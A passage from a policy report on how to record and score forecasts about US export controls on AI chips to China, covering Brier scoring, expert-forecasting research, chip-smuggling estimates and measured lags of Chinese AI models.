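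| Data-centre companies lose more than $1 billion of sales to the rule in its first year | 25% | Company accounts and BIS licence records |

Before the control starts, officials should check that they can get the evidence needed to judge the advice. Matthew Borman, the former senior BIS official, says in Export Compliance Daily's *Former Official* that exporters use only about half of the licences BIS approves, so a count of approvals is a poor measure of what left the country. He adds that BIS only began to get a good view of shipments under its licences in George W. Bush's second term, and that it still lacks complete information on goods leaving third countries. A prediction about chips passing through Malaysia may therefore be impossible to settle unless Malaysia shares its records.

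Some useful warnings also lead officials to prevent the predicted outcome. If an adviser predicts heavy smuggling and BIS responds by hiring investigators, smuggling may fall and the adviser will look wrong. She can avoid this by giving two probabilities, one with the extra investigators and one without. Officials can then score the one that matches what BIS did, though they can't score the other.

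The predictions can stay secret while the control is new. BIS could leave a sealed copy with GAO so that nobody can quietly edit them.

A review date requires officials to reconsider a control, while an expiry date ends the control unless they act. BIS already has a category for newly controlled technologies whose entries lapse after a year unless BIS extends them. In January 2020 it used this category for software that trains AI to analyse satellite images, and it later extended the entry. But renewal can become routine. After the main export-control statute lapsed in 2001, presidents kept the controls in force under emergency powers, issuing a new notice every year, until Congress passed a new law in 2018. A deadline is more useful if officials must compare the recorded predictions with the results before they renew a control.

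### The Brier score

In 1950 Glenn Brier, an American meteorologist, proposed a way to score weather forecasts that works for any event that either happens or doesn't. The scorer counts each event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, subtracts the forecast probability, squares the result, and averages the squares over all the events. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

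Here two invented advisers forecast the same four events, of which the first two happen.

| Event | Happened? | Adviser A | A's squared error | Adviser B | B's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rival sells an equivalent chip | Yes | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| Smuggling passes a stated level | Yes | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| Exporters lose over $1 billion | No | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
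| An ally refuses to join the control | No | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| **Average** | | | **0.145** | | **0.183** |

A wins despite a bad miss on exporters' losses, because A was more confident about the other three and right each time.

Four cases are weak evidence of whether A or B forecasts better. If the ally had refused, A would have scored 0.295 and B 0.233, so a single event would have reversed the ranking. Even if B's probabilities were exactly right, A would still get the better score by luck about 36% of the time. With 40 independent events of the same kind, that figure falls to about 7%.

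BIS issues only a few major controls a year, and events around one control are rarely independent. A good Chinese chip, for example, would both cut smuggling and increase exporters' losses. To build a usable record of advisers' accuracy, officials would have to ask many smaller questions about quarterly shipments, product launches and licence applications. They would also have to ask every adviser the same questions, so that no one looks better just for getting easier ones.

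Advisers can also expect a better score if they report what they believe. An adviser who thinks an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so and a worse 0.30 by claiming certainty. This helps somewhat against the exaggeration in Crawford and Sobel's model, although a chip company with billions of dollars at stake may accept a bad score.

### How well experts forecast

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting some 28,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) he reported that they did little better than chance and worse than simple statistical rules. Specialists hardly beat well-informed people from other fields. Forecasters who drew on many ideas and doubted themselves did better than those who explained everything with one big theory.

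Tetlock's later work was more encouraging. An American intelligence research agency ran a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015, and the team he led with Barbara Mellers won using forecasts from thousands of volunteers. Roughly the top 2%, whom the team called superforecasters, mostly kept their lead in later years. Brief training in probability and working in teams both improved accuracy.

That tournament also produced the closest thing to a test of in-house against outside advice. Goldstein and colleagues (2015) compared the volunteers' combined forecasts with those of a market in which intelligence staff, who could see secret material, traded on the same questions. The volunteers were roughly 30% more accurate, but the two groups' forecasts were combined differently, which may explain some of the gap. The questions also concerned world politics rather than engineering, and the volunteers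 had no commercial interest in the answers, unlike most of the people who advise BIS. There is no such comparison for technology controls. BIS has not published what its own staff and its advisory committees each expected from the 2022 chip rule.

More recently, the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gathered forecasts, including some about AI, from 169 superforecasters and specialists. Of its 172 questions, 38 now have answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the two groups were almost equally accurate overall, but both greatly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and specialists 8.6%, to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. Across four such AI questions, specialists gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%,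 and superforecasters 9.7%.

The errors ran in both directions. Both groups expected clean-energy technology to advance faster than it did. Specialists' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, but the actual price was $7.50.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two crude rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Many of the questions suited those rules because they concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Still, an official who hears that a rival is five years from a substitute should compare that estimate with the trend in the rival's chips over the last five years.

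Combining forecasts helped far more than choosing between superforecasters and specialists. The median forecast beat the typical individual by about one standard deviation, whereas the best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18. Part of the gain from combining is arithmetic. Averaging the two invented advisers' probabilities gives a score of 0.151, better than the 0.164 average of their separate scores, though adviser A alone still does slightly better. Since nobody knows beforehand which adviser will do better, averaging is usually the safer choice.

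### The 2023 forecasts of smuggling

Grunewald and Aird (2023) published *AI chip smuggling into China* on 4 October 2023, a year after the first chip rule, with forecasts precise enough to check against what happened. They expected hundreds of restricted chips to reach China in 2023, with a 95% range of 25 to 5,000. Later that month, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gave a similar figure (CNAS, 2023). For 2025, Grunewald and Aird assumed that people linked to China would attempt large-scale smuggling and that governments would take no new measures against it. On those assumptions, they forecast 5,500 chips, with a range of 150 to 200,000, and about a 20% chance of more than 25,000.

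*Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by the AI research group Epoch AI, gives the best later estimate, about 280,000 chips in 2025, with a range of 110,000 to 751,000. The central figure is about 50 times the forecast and above the forecast's 95% range. Even the low end of the study's range is more than four times 25,000, so the 20% forecast has a squared error of 0.64.

Epoch AI had to guess at some important inputs. One of its two methods starts from chips that prosecutors or journalists say went missing and assumes these are about a quarter of the total, though the true share could be from 10% to 80%. The other multiplies the number of sellers in China by their likely sales. The forecast looks far too low by either method. During about three months in 2025, when China could not legally buy Nvidia's H20, sellers reportedly sold more than $1 billion of chips, which Epoch AI converts to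 about 24,000.

The forecasters' assumptions account for little of the error. They had assumed no new measures against smuggling, but such measures should have reduced it, so the failure of that assumption makes the miss look worse. However, less than two weeks after the forecast, BIS announced that it would restrict the A800 and H800, which Chinese companies had been buying legally, and this gave buyers much more reason to smuggle. Grunewald and Aird had seen that fixed thresholds would make smuggling more attractive over time, but they did not give a separate forecast for a tighter rule.

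The study predicted how smuggling would work much better than it predicted the scale. In one of its two scenarios, smugglers set up real cloud-computing companies abroad as fronts and ordered in bulk, and its list of likely routes included Malaysia and Singapore. This resembles the allegations about Megaspeed, which denies smuggling. An official who read the study in 2023 would have known where to look but would have prepared for a much smaller problem.

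The later estimates are not wholly independent of the forecaster. Grunewald also worked on the CNAS (2025) estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the model behind it. The overlap does not benefit him much, since both studies show that his earlier forecast was far too low.

### Predictions about China's own chips

CNAS also expected in 2023 that Chinese chips would lag "for years to come". Nobody can give this forecast a Brier score, because it has no date and no measure of performance, but it has held up reasonably well for three years. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the original price. Buyers would probably not pay that premium if a Chinese chip did the same job.

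According to *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), officials were too optimistic in 2022. They relied on connection speed and underestimated how far a developer could get by using large numbers of weaker chips. The most public surprise came in 2023, when Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro, a phone whose main chip was made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. CSIS describes the phone as Huawei's return to a 5G business that American controls had effectively closed to it. However, a phone chip is very different from a chip for training AI.

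Borman concludes that the controls have kept Chinese factories from making the most advanced chips. He points out that the chips China obtained but should not have had were not made in its own factories. He helped run the controls, so he is judging his own work, but his claim is specific enough for an outsider to check by taking a chip apart.

### Predictions about Chinese models

In June 2023 the AI policy researcher Helen Toner and two co-authors wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that China "trails years, not months" in large language models. They were answering Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had argued that regulation might let China pull ahead. Five months later, ChinaTalk's *Putting China's Top LLMs to the Test* observed that hardly anyone had checked the claim by trying the models.

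Later measurements contradict it. Epoch AI finds that since 2023 Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Its data run to about the end of 2025, and CAISI's evaluations provide data for 2026.

| Model and measure | Lag behind the equivalent American model |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, on tests its developer chose | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, on CAISI's tests | About 8 months |
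| GLM-5.2, all CAISI's tests | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2, CAISI's cyber tests only | About 4 months |

CAISI (2026) calculated its figure for DeepSeek with a method from school examinations. The method estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, as if the models were pupils and the tasks were exam questions. CAISI then looked for when an American model reached the same ability. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving.

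CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) uses the same method and reports the shorter lags for that model, which came out in June. Two models are too few to show that the gap is closing.

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda. That suspicion is fair, because CAISI belongs to the department that runs the export controls. In CAISI's favour, it chose its tests before seeing the results, included some that developers had never seen, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. Its estimate of eight months is also close to the seven months that Epoch AI found independently.

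Other measures make the gap between US and Chinese AI look very small. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from a state-owned newspaper, puts it at around 3%, and Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports a similar conclusion from Stanford University's annual AI Index. Differences between scores shrink when a test is too easy. On one of CAISI's mathematics tests, DeepSeek V4 scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%, but on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, they scored 44% and 78%.

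The release of Kimi K3 in July shows why officials should name the test in advance. A day after the launch, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared America's commanding lead "gone". In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) counted the results that K3's developer had published and found that K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of 35 tests and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. A week later, British and American testers reported, in results published by NIST, that K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5. In another test, the American models took full control of the target program in about 20 of 41 cases and K3 in none. These results can all be correct, but an official worried about cyberattacks should care most about the two tests NIST published, while one worried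 about lost customers should look at the developer's results.

### What the controls caused

A lag of seven or eight months is by itself weak evidence of what the export controls did, because China lagged before they existed. Ding and Xiao (2023) reviewed 26 Chinese models in *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*. Jeffrey Ding explained in Asterisk's *What We Get Wrong About AI & China* that Chinese laboratories took one and a half to two years to match GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. The gap has therefore shrunk since October 2022. Comparing the gap before and after the controls cannot settle whether they worked, because a critic can conclude that they failed and a supporter can reply that the gap would have closed completely without them.

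Several other things changed in the same years. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, writes that China's practice of publishing its models has kept its developers close to the frontier despite their shortage of computing power. Axios mentions smuggled chips and Anthropic's accusation that Chinese laboratories trained their models on millions of exchanges with American models, a technique called distillation. The controls also took time to have an effect. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which BIS did not restrict until November 2023, so that model's success is evidence about the gap in the first rule, not about the rule that replaced it.

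The effect is easier to estimate in two steps, from the controls to computing power and from computing power to models. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including 660,000 smuggled, or between 8% and 9% of a world total of roughly 22 million. If Chinese companies would otherwise have bought 20% of the world's supply, the controls cut their computing power by more than half. If they would have bought only 10%, the cut was about 15%. Nobody recorded a forecast of that share in 2022, and anyone who estimates it now already knows what happened.

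The evidence for the second step is mostly testimony. In January 2026, executives at a Beijing conference named limited computing power and American export controls as major obstacles, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. They estimated that American infrastructure was ten to a hundred times the size of China's. They know their own constraints better than anyone in Washington, but a laboratory that is behind also has a reason to blame scarce chips. Even if they are right, the gap exists partly because American companies have much more money to spend.

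The controls probably slowed Chinese developers somewhat, since people paid large premiums and broke the law to get round them. Whether the delay was two months or a year is unknown. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that the lag might grow to nine months, but blamed export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation together, which does little to show how much the controls contributed.

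To make the next judgement easier, officials could ask forecasters before a control begins to predict China's share of the world's computing power in two years, with and without the control. The forecast without the control can never be scored, but a forecaster who has done well on many scorable questions deserves more trust on that one. Officials can also look for comparison groups, as Crosignani and colleagues did when they compared suppliers of listed Chinese companies with similar exporters. BIS could compare Chinese laboratories that relied on rented foreign chips with those that owned their chips, before and after the remote-access rule. If the rule works, the renters should fall behind the owners.

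In January 2026, Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said at a conference in Beijing that the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years was less than 20%. To score this forecast, someone must first choose a test for overtaking.
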